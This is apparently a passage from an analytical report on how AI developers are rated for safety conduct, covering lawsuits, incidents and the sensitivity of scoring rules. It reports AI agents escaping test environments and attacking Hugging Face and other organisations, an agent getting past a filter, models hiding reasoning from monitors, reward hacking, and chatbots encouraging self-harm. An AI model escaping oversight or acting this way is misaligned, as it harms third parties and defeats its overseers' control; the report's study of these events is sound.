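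| Shooting at Florida State University | Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT advised the attacker on guns, ammunition, timing and location | Denied responsibility; said it gave facts available from public sources and that the company had helped the authorities |
| Overdose of a 19-year-old in Texas | His parents say ChatGPT told him a combination of drugs was safe, after OpenAI had removed safeguards | Said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since updated the model |
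| Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | His parents say OpenAI deliberately dropped safety protocols in the months before his death | None recorded |

The Canadian case is the most informative about OpenAI's own conduct, as opposed to ChatGPT's. The attacker killed eight people and injured nearly 30. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, but its systems missed a second account that the attacker opened. The company initially said that the chats had not met its threshold for a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly, and OpenAI made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. OpenAI had a written rule, but if the reports are right, its own staff could see that the rule was leading to the wrong decision.

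OpenAI responded more quickly to some other problems. When an update made GPT-4o, an earlier model, flatter users and agree with them too readily, OpenAI withdrew the update worldwide. Since GPT-5.3, it has also tested how its models handle mental-health crises.

Two days before the Institute's cut-off, Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida wants financial penalties and an order changing how OpenAI collects data on children under 13, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and steer people towards real help. The Institute's list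 of OpenAI incidents includes Florida's criminal investigation but not this lawsuit.

### OpenAI since June 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased, in an isolated environment. Agents running on the models got out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had given the agents an almost impossible task, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in the company's infrastructure.

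METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

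The most damaging fact is OpenAI's acknowledgment, reported by KPBS, that it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The breakout was therefore more than bad luck with an unpredictable model, even if nobody had foreseen this particular attack.

Several state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That wording is misleading if it suggests a public launch, since CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the models were in a test and that one of them had never been available to the public.

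California went further and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of:

- misleading the public about how unsafe its products are;
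- discouraging employees from speaking up about safety;
- obstructing the investigation, by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

All of these are allegations, but one figure in the case is stronger evidence. California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the state is quoting OpenAI accurately, the company has admitted to that number, though outsiders can't tell how serious the typical case was. A separate case involved a Medicare portal. Inc. Russia reports that California's complaint also mentions RubyGems (a library of shared code), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, and that some incidents exposed employees' personal data.

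OpenAI says the suit seems to single it out for a problem that all the big developers have found, CBS News reports. This objection has some merit. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions to keep the models in line. It would also be unfair to compare OpenAI's 80 cases with the handful its rivals have announced, because only OpenAI's total came out of a state investigation.

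OpenAI also did several things after the attack that count in its favour. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that in September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

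Later that month OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November and had the lowest rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker. This suggests that the extra time helped, although a comparison of two different models is weak evidence.

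Pausing training is expensive, so these pauses are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a promise would be. OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the level at which its framework requires adequate safeguards even during development. OpenAI roughly followed the framework in August and September, but in July it had been running dangerous tests with monitoring that its own researchers found inadequate.

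OpenAI has since let four outside research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, examine its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that they can access experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring tools. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by models, but it can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI may also withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. Zvi calls the groups "somewhat embedded evaluators", which seems about right.

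### Google DeepMind

Google's list of lawsuits looks worse than it is because five of the six families' cases in the Institute's entry concern Character.AI, a chatbot company that former Google employees founded. In the best-known case, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to kill himself, and that Google was a "co-creator" because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and managed its own models. The parties settled all five cases in 2026, so no court decided how much responsibility Google bore.

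The sixth case is about Gemini. Joel Gavalas alleges that the chatbot drew his 36-year-old son into a simulated romantic relationship and drove him to suicide in October 2025. Google says Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred the son to a crisis hotline many times. If the reviewers noticed that only one of the six cases involved Google's own model, that would help explain why Google got the same grade for current harms as OpenAI.

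Google's retreats from its commitments are better documented than its harms. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted those exclusions in February 2025. Around 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, urged Google's chief executive in a letter in April 2026 not to deepen its work with the Pentagon, and by 1 May Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Google argues that democracies should lead in AI for national security. It also says it remains committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it did not publicly seek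 firm limits from the Pentagon.

Its safety framework is similarly loose. The Institute's reviewers objected to the voided pause commitment and could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Google DeepMind gains on conduct mainly from its research and watermarks.

The problem of agents leaving their tests has reached Google too, since Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test.

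### Anthropic

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to be simulations, but Anthropic had set them up wrongly and the targets were real. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, the more powerful Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that by September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

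A conduct score can include only conduct that outsiders know about. The misconfigured tests dated back to April, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The reviewers did not know about the problem when they gave Anthropic the best grade for current harms, even though they were reading benchmark results for Opus 4.7.

Anthropic found and announced these incidents itself, as it had with the hacking campaign it detected in September 2025. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. It banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report, but critics said the report left out the technical detail security experts needed to check its claims. In August 2026, after the breaches, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks,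 according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's reputation for openness with staff has also held up so far. It renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and the Institute found no publicly reported case of retaliation.

Anthropic's military work is the most contested part of its record. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude may have played a role in the February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, as part of a targeting system built with the contractor Palantir. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not "even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. The American military investigation had not finished when the Institute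 stopped collecting evidence, so Claude's role remains an allegation. Amodei's answer is troubling whatever the investigation finds, because it shows that Anthropic could not check whether its customer was keeping to the limits.

After Anthropic refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic sued, calling the label illegal retaliation. If *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) is right, a federal judge ruled the label unlawful in August. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in the meantime.

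The other main charge against Anthropic is that it weakened its pause commitment. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Institute was unimpressed because the pause would happen only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

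Within a few months, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had each suspended some of their training without waiting for anyone else. Their conduct was better than their new written policies required. But the pauses were short, and both companies made them after their agents had broken into other people's systems.

*AISN #86* reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A statement criticising the company's risk-taking had come out the day before, and by 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and publishes the newsletter, so this account is not neutral. The Center also runs the benchmark dashboard on which Claude came first. The ranking and the criticism are compatible, because a company can make the best-behaved models on the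 market and still take unacceptable risks in building the next ones.

### Whether events since June could change the top three

OpenAI leads Google DeepMind 2.28 to 2.01 in the published index, a gap of about 1.6 grade points summed over the six domains. OpenAI would lose that lead if it dropped a third of a grade in five domains and Google DeepMind's grades stayed the same.

That is possible, because the events since June bear on five domains. The Hugging Face attack, a testing failure that caused real harm, concerns Risk Assessment and Current Harms. The missing monitoring falls under Existential Safety, which has an indicator for how companies monitor models they use internally. California's claims that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up and withheld information about incidents concern Governance and Information Sharing, but reviewers may hesitate to act on unproven claims. Reviewers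 may also give OpenAI credit for its pauses and for letting outsiders in, and mark Google down for Gemini's breaches.

If the score counts only frameworks and current harms, OpenAI's second place is less secure. Lowering its grade for current harms by one step, from C to C-, would let Google DeepMind pass it once conduct made up half of the score.

Anthropic's lead is more secure. It would fall behind OpenAI in the full index only if it lost about 2.3 grade points more than OpenAI did, and its known breaches are fewer than OpenAI's and of the same kind. The gap could narrow if more breaches come to light. Both companies and outside researchers are now examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly, according to Parekh, who cites Axios.

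Anthropic and OpenAI may face a harder test when they decide whether to release their most advanced unreleased models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays another Axios report that employees at both companies doubt some of these models can be released safely. Some of the models reportedly show signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. If one company released such a model and the other held back, that would be a better reason to reorder the top two than anything in their written frameworks.

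## Scoring rules that move a developer when its conduct has not changed

A developer can move up or down a conduct ranking without doing anything differently if a rater changes how it treats missing scores, incident counts or dates. Investors know this problem from ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six prominent agencies and sorted their disagreements into three kinds.

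Scope differs when one agency covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another ignores. Measurement differs when two agencies cover the same topic but judge it by different evidence, such as whether a company has a code of conduct or how often it breaks the law. Weight differs when they agree on the topic and the evidence but not on how much it should count. Berg and colleagues calculated that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. They also found a rater effect, meaning that an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored that company on particular topics.

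These shares may not hold for AI developers. But if AI safety ratings behave at all like ESG ratings, the earlier calculation of crossing weights leaves out most of what raters disagree about, because it varies only the weight and keeps every score fixed.

### What a missing score is worth

Alibaba Cloud has no result for one of the six tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, and the Future of Life Institute left that test out of its average. Lower scores are better on the dashboard, and other rules would have given Alibaba other places:

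| Treatment of the missing score | Alibaba's average | Place among seven |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 46.9 | 3 |
| Leave it out for Alibaba only (as published) | 56.3 | 5 |
| Use the average of the other six developers, 68.5 | 58.3 | 6 |
| Use the worst score of the other six, 90.9 | 62.1 | 7 |
| Drop the test for everyone | 56.3 | 7 |

Counting a blank as zero usually hurts a company, but here it would be the most favorable rule because zero is a perfect score. The worst-score rule treats a missing result as a bad one, which would make sense if Alibaba had refused to provide one. But the Center for AI Safety runs the dashboard, so the gap probably has nothing to do with Alibaba's conduct.

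Missing scores matter more for Meta, which has no benchmark scores at all. Suppose a reviewer weighed all nine Current Harms indicators equally and graded an average benchmark record as a C. Giving Meta that average would raise its Current Harms grade from 0.7 to about 1.28, and Z.ai would then pass Meta at a conduct weight of 70% instead of 50%. Counting the missing scores as zero would lower the grade to about 0.39, and Z.ai would pass Meta at 43%.

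The Institute gave zero points wherever it had no information about the text of a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and it scored zero. xAI did not return the survey, but the Institute used its answers from the previous edition, and xAI scored 1.0. If blanks had counted as the average of the other developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai would each have scored about 3.8, well ahead of xAI and Alibaba Cloud, both of which had disclosed something. Zero is the better rule for documents because a company can always publish them, and averaging would reward it for disclosing nothing.

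The case for a score of zero is weaker when the question is whether a company punishes whistleblowers, because no company can prove that it has never done so. It can still offer some evidence, and the Institute's notes on good practice suggest an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

The Institute's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no reported cases. Some saw nothing to evaluate, and others noted that no retaliation was on record. A reviewer who gives Z.ai an F on the other three governance indicators and weighs all four equally would give it a D for governance if they treat the empty record as an A, and an F if they don't. With seven reviewers, one reviewer switching between these treatments would move Z.ai's overall score by about 0.02. Z.ai's published lead over Alibaba Cloud, which has a documented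 dismissal, is 0.01, so a switch could put Z.ai behind.

Some raters leave out a company that doesn't reply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Z.ai did not respond, so it has no score. The Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, marked down Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI for not answering its survey.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of AI agents on the market, separates "None found", meaning no public information, from "None", meaning a confirmed absence. The Future of Life Institute also writes "None found" in its watermarking entries. But once a reviewer turns that entry into a grade, readers can't tell whether the reviewer treated it as missing information or as a confirmed absence.

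### Incidents per user

A company whose products reach more people will have more incidents, even if its products are no more dangerous. Autonomy also raises the count, because an agent that works alone for hours takes far more actions than a chatbot that answers one question. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Google's parent, Alphabet. Anthropic is also among the private companies linked to the most incidents. A ranking by raw counts would therefore put Anthropic, which has the best conduct grade, near the bottom.

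Raw incident counts also change over time for reasons that have little to do with how careful a developer is. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 36 incidents for Facebook, 28 for Google and 20 for OpenAI in an earlier count of one incident database. By late 2026 OpenAI had overtaken Facebook's owner, Meta. The two counts come from different studies, but part of the change must reflect the growth of ChatGPT from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million that December.

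Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw incident count mixes how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use the system (its exposure, or opportunity for harm), and how often each use causes harm. They tested their approach on US users' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. By their estimate, there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

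This estimate can't rank the companies, however, because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot. One of those figures is that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not published an equivalent figure for Gemini.

The following example is hypothetical. Company A runs a very popular chatbot, and company B sells mostly coding agents.

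| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents in a year | 40 | 4 |
| Weekly users | 800 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per 100 million weekly users | 5 | 20 |
| Agent tasks in a year | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per 100 million agent tasks | 40 | 1 |

Developer A looks ten times worse than B by number of incidents, B looks four times worse per user, and A looks forty times worse per agent task. All three figures are correct. Dividing by agent tasks is unfair to A if most of its incidents come from ordinary chats. Dividing by users is unfair to B because B's users each run about 20 agent tasks a year, while A's run about one for every eight users.

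Raters have not agreed on a denominator, partly because companies rarely publish usage data. For most kinds of AI harm, that data is either unpublished or doesn't exist, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Even with full data, different harms would need different denominators. Suicides after months of conversation should be counted against the number of vulnerable users, and frauds against the number of people targeted, which only the criminals know. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether harm per use was rising or falling when they applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

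Dividing by the number of users doesn't work for accidents inside a company. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, no customer was using them. The sensible denominator would be the number of test runs, or perhaps the hours that agents spent running. California claims that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times but gives neither number, so outsiders can't tell whether 80 is a lot.

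A rater can also reasonably count total harm without dividing it by usage. A company chooses to release a product to hundreds of millions of people, and the people it harms are no better off because many others used it safely. Total harm is the better measure of how much damage a company does, while harm per use is the better measure of how careful it is. Raters should state which of the two a conduct score is meant to measure.

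### Who reported the incident

The Future of Life Institute recorded incidents at all eight developers. Its entries are very unevenly distributed when sorted by who first made each case public.

| Developer | Made public by the company | Made public by others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacking campaign that used Claude | Possible role in the Minab strike (press) |
| OpenAI | None | Five cases (prosecutors, press, families' lawsuits) |
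| Google DeepMind | None | Six lawsuits by families |
| Meta | None | Child-safety case and companion chatbots (state attorney general) |
| xAI | None | Grok's sexualised images (press, researchers) |
| Z.ai | None | Excessive data collection (Chinese government agency) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Agent that mined cryptocurrency | None |
| DeepSeek | Cyberattacks on its own service | Unprotected database (security company) |

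If Alibaba's researchers had left the cryptocurrency episode out of their paper, the company would have had a clean incident record, and probably nobody outside it would have known. A rater who only counts incidents would then have ranked Alibaba higher. The Institute tries to correct for this by also judging whether a company disclosed an incident and fixed the problem, and its reviewers gave Alibaba credit. But they can't mark down another company for an incident it kept quiet about.

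A company that searches its logs carefully will have more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't look. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares growth in AI use with growth in incidents, lists this among the biases in its data, since the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic partly reflect how much each company spends on detection. Press reports are also biased, because journalists report more incidents when AI gets more attention, which tends to happen as more people use it.

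An outside investigation can suddenly change a developer's count of known losses of control, even though all of them had already happened, as California's did for OpenAI if the state's figure is right. A ranking that compared that figure with rivals' own announcements would mostly measure which company an outsider had investigated.

New reporting laws in the EU and California may not solve this. They require the largest developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires the authorities to publish the reports. Existing databases contain only what someone has made public or volunteered. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that these databases lack the activity logs and system details that would show what caused an incident. A rater would need that information to judge whether a company had been careless or unlucky.

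### Which country's law applies

The guide to Chinese regulation that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers sorts the rules by how much force they have. Authorities can enforce national laws and regulations with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can suspend a service. Technical standards aren't binding, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules. Drafts have no legal force, although companies often prepare for them. The Institute considers it unclear whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow Chinese drafts.

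The Institute thinks this regulation largely explains the three Chinese developers' ratings, but the effect probably differs by domain. Binding Chinese rules cover privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, both of which count towards Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. No binding national rule explicitly covers the severe risks of the most advanced models, and both companies got an F in Risk Assessment. All three developers are subject to the same law, so it can't explain why DeepSeek did worse than the other two on Current Harms.

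If credit for Chinese law raised Z.ai's grade on current harms by one step, and a stricter reviewer removed that credit, the grade would fall to a D+. Z.ai would then pass Meta at a conduct weight of about 0.63 instead of 0.5, even though neither company's conduct had changed.

Whether a rating should give credit for conduct the law requires depends on the rating's purpose. A user who wants to know whether a Chinese chatbot labels its output doesn't care if the company labels it willingly. An investor or regulator who wants to know how a company would behave without the law should not give it credit for obeying. Both purposes are reasonable, but they need separate grades.

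Whichever rule a rater picks should apply to every country. California already requires large developers to give certain staff an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. The Institute still gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI a zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, presumably because none of them had disclosed such a system. But for watermarking, it gave the Chinese companies a "yes" based on a national standard. If a legal duty counts as evidence of watermarking, it should also carry some weight for anonymous reporting.

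### When the evidence starts and stops

The Institute's cut-off of 3 June 2026 excluded the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which came to light that summer, although some of Anthropic's had happened in April. A cut-off date therefore excludes earlier events that have not yet come to light as well as later ones, and companies that are slow to look for incidents are likely to have more of these earlier events excluded.

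A developer's score can also depend on how far back a rater looks. Alibaba dismissed a whistleblower in 2021. In its notes on whistleblowing, the Institute suggests counting evidence from the last 24 months twice as much as older evidence, but nobody outside the panel knows whether reviewers did this. If a rater ignored everything older than 24 months, Alibaba would have no retaliation on record, like Z.ai and DeepSeek.

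A single grade may combine the test results of a new model with the protections of an older one. The benchmark scores for xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come from Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, but the entries on safeguards and privacy describe Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max. This is understandable, since companies release models every few months.

### When benchmarks and incidents disagree

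xAI's published benchmark averages match or beat Google DeepMind's on all four sets, and its incident record is far worse. The four sets mainly test what a model writes and how it acts in text-based tasks, so they could hardly have picked up Grok's image scandal. Incidents also lag behind the models. OpenAI says it has since updated the version of ChatGPT that a Texas teenager consulted before his fatal overdose, and a benchmark run in May 2026 measures the newer model.

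Benchmark results also depend on how persistently testers attack the models. Gray Swan's tracker reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts, and iAfrica notes that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Stopping after one attempt would make most models look safer and might well change their ranking.

A reviewer who combines benchmarks and incidents into one letter grade must choose how much each counts, and that choice can decide which developer ranks higher. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might give xAI a C on benchmarks and an F on incidents, and DeepSeek a D on benchmarks and a C- on incidents. xAI would rank higher if incidents made up less than about 37% of the grade, and DeepSeek would rank higher if they made up more. The published grades, F for xAI and D- for DeepSeek, don't show what weight the reviewers used.

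The rater effect that Berg and colleagues found could make this worse. When the evidence is mixed, a reviewer who already trusts a company can rely on its good benchmark results and treat lawsuits against it as unproven, and do the opposite for a company they distrust.

### What reweighting can reveal

Changing the weights shows how much a ranking depends on the balance between scores that a rater has published separately. This works for frameworks against current harms, because the Institute publishes a grade for each, and it would work for benchmarks against incidents if the Institute graded those separately too. Reweighting can also test some questions of scope, since giving a domain a weight of zero is the same as leaving it out. The earlier crossing weights are therefore still useful despite Berg and colleagues' 6%. The agencies in that study differed moderately in their weights, whereas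 moving from documents alone to conduct alone changes what the rating covers.

Reweighting can't show what produced a score. Z.ai's C- counts as 1.7 at every weight, whether it reflects careful work, Chinese law or a lack of journalists looking into the company. Reweighting also can't add incidents that nobody reported or adjust counts that nobody divided by the number of users. Giving conduct more weight makes these problems worse, because any error in the conduct score then counts for more.

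To find such effects, a rater has to change the rule, score the companies again and see whether the order holds. On the published grades, Z.ai passes Meta once conduct makes up 50% of the score. Counting Meta's missing benchmarks as average and deducting one step from Z.ai for Chinese law are both defensible changes, and together they raise that threshold to about 98%.

SaferAI publishes its scores for safety frameworks, so anyone who dislikes one of the scoring rules can replace it and recalculate. Outsiders can do this only roughly for the Institute's index, because the reviewers' grades are confidential. None of the conduct ratings that cover the Chinese developers allows it for both companies' actions and their models' behaviour.

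## Whether scoring documents favours firms with strong documentation teams

A company with enough good policy writers could in theory earn a high document score without being any safer. Nobody can test this directly, because no developer publishes how many people write its frameworks, system cards and survey answers. Tests must use a stand-in, such as the quality of the documents or how much effort a company puts into answering a rater's questions.

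The suspicion breaks down into three claims that the published evidence can partly test:

- Companies with better documents fall further short of them in practice.
- Companies that cooperate with a rater get higher scores for it.
- Good documents don't predict good conduct.

Raters could reward companies for answering a survey even if the companies that answer also behave better.

### The gap between documents and conduct

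Subtracting a company's Current Harms grade from its Safety Frameworks grade gives a rough measure of how much better its written policy is than its conduct. The table shows this gap for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades. A positive gap means the framework got the better grade. Because each letter covers a band of scores, the table also gives the range in which the true gap could lie. The last column uses the Information Sharing grade instead of the Safety Frameworks grade.

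| Developer | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Gap | Possible range | Gap using Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | C- | D- | +1.0 | +0.7 to +1.3 | +0.6 |
| xAI | D | F | +1.0 | +0.3 to +1.3 | +1.0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | +0.3 | 0 to +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Anthropic | B- | B- | 0 | -0.3 to +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 0 | -0.3 to +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0 | -0.7 to +0.7 | +0.7 |
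| DeepSeek | F | D- | -0.7 | -1.0 to 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | -1.0 | -1.3 to -0.7 | -0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | -1.0 | -1.3 to -0.7 | -0.7 |

The largest gaps belong to Meta, whose framework is middling, and xAI, whose framework is the weakest of the five that exist. Anthropic has the best framework grade and no gap. Google DeepMind also has no gap, and OpenAI's is small enough to be due to rounding. If skilled writers were raising companies' rankings, the largest gaps should instead belong to the companies with the best frameworks.

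Good writing can't explain xAI's gap, because its framework is poor and its conduct grade is the lowest possible. xAI and Meta both offer AI products to users of large social networks, where Grok's sexualised images spread and Meta's child-safety troubles arose. Meta's gap is also new, since the company had a D+ in both columns in the winter edition.

Even a weak framework raises a company's score. xAI's D for its framework adds about 0.17 to its overall score of 0.65. Without those points, xAI would score about 0.48, level with DeepSeek, which has no framework and scores 0.47. A document that reviewers called "effectively non-binding" may therefore account for xAI's whole lead over DeepSeek.

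This test is biased towards finding a problem because the framework grade is part of the gap, so a company with a high framework grade will tend to have a larger gap by arithmetic alone. Across the nine companies, the correlation between framework grade and gap is 0.42, on a scale from -1 to 1. It would be about 0.7 if frameworks and conduct were unrelated. The gaps therefore give little support to the idea that companies that write better frameworks behave worse than their documents suggest.

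They also predate the news that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broken into other organisations' systems. If each of these three companies' Current Harms grades were one step lower, the gaps would be 0.6 for OpenAI, 0.4 for Anthropic and 0.3 for Google DeepMind, still smaller than Meta's or xAI's.

In the Information Sharing column, by contrast, all six Western companies have gaps between +0.6 and +1.0, and none of the three Chinese companies has a positive gap. Reviewers graded Information Sharing about 0.3 higher than Current Harms on average, but that doesn't explain the split between Western and Chinese companies. Half of the Information Sharing indicators are based on voluntary schemes and statements that mostly originated in the West. One is a G7 reporting scheme, and the Institute notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Western companies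 are also easier to sue and investigate, which lowers their conduct grades. Scoring disclosure seems to favour companies from places where voluntary disclosure is normal, which is a different bias from favouring companies with strong documentation teams.

### Whether cooperating with raters pays

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and took the top five places in its ranking. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the five respondents would fill the top five places about one time in 126. xAI answered the survey for the winter edition and came fourth, then skipped the next survey and came seventh.

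The link between answering the survey and ranking in the top five is partly circular, because answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If reviewers weighed those indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F for answering would add about 0.07 points to a firm's overall score. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. If Alibaba had answered and Z.ai had not, they would probably have swapped places, and the respondents would still have been the top five.

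The same 0.07 accounts for very little of xAI's 0.52 fall. Meta, the lowest of the four American respondents, leads Alibaba by 0.45, so the indicator may have decided fifth place, but it can't have put the top four where they are.

Survey answers can also raise grades in other domains, such as whistleblowing. Google has not published its whistleblowing policy but described it in the survey. It got only 2 out of 10 for how accessible the policy is, but full marks for protecting staff who go to the press as a last resort. Anthropic got zero for that protection and OpenAI got five.

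Google's average of 5.6 may be too low. The Institute averaged the 29 points within five groups, then averaged the groups. Google scored 10 on all four AI-specific points, but the table gives it 9 for that group. With a 10, its overall average would be about 5.8, the highest of any company, although outsiders cannot read the policy being scored.

Answering doesn't guarantee good marks. Z.ai answered and still scored zero for whistleblowing. Openness can even bring criticism, as it did for OpenAI over the timing of its outside testing.

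The survey lets companies report on their own follow-through. The Institute's entries on the Seoul commitments record how far each signatory has put its framework into practice. Anthropic's framework is "substantially implemented", according to its survey response, and Meta's entry has the same wording. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, implementation is in progress. A reviewer who took these entries at face value would rank Meta ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on follow-through, but the panel did not grade their conduct that way.

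### Effort, size and inside knowledge

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* asked companies to prepare reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 did, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney. The companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and the researchers concluded that scores depend heavily on the effort companies put in.

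The published averages imply that the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 out of 100 and the other six about 25. Most of the difference comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78. The other four, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged in the mid-thirties. Anthropic left its report to the researchers and still beat all four with 46. It disclosed more than OpenAI did, and the only things OpenAI alone disclosed were its rewards for reporting flaws in its AI and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

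Rewarding effort is fair in a transparency index, because the index measures what companies publish. When the researchers first asked for reports in 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. But companies can disclose something for one edition and then stop. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

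Large companies can presumably afford more writers, so size is another proxy for documentation capacity. The evidence on size is contradictory. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, ranked in the middle of the transparency index, behind the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. In Wang and colleagues' study of White House commitments, the Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies.

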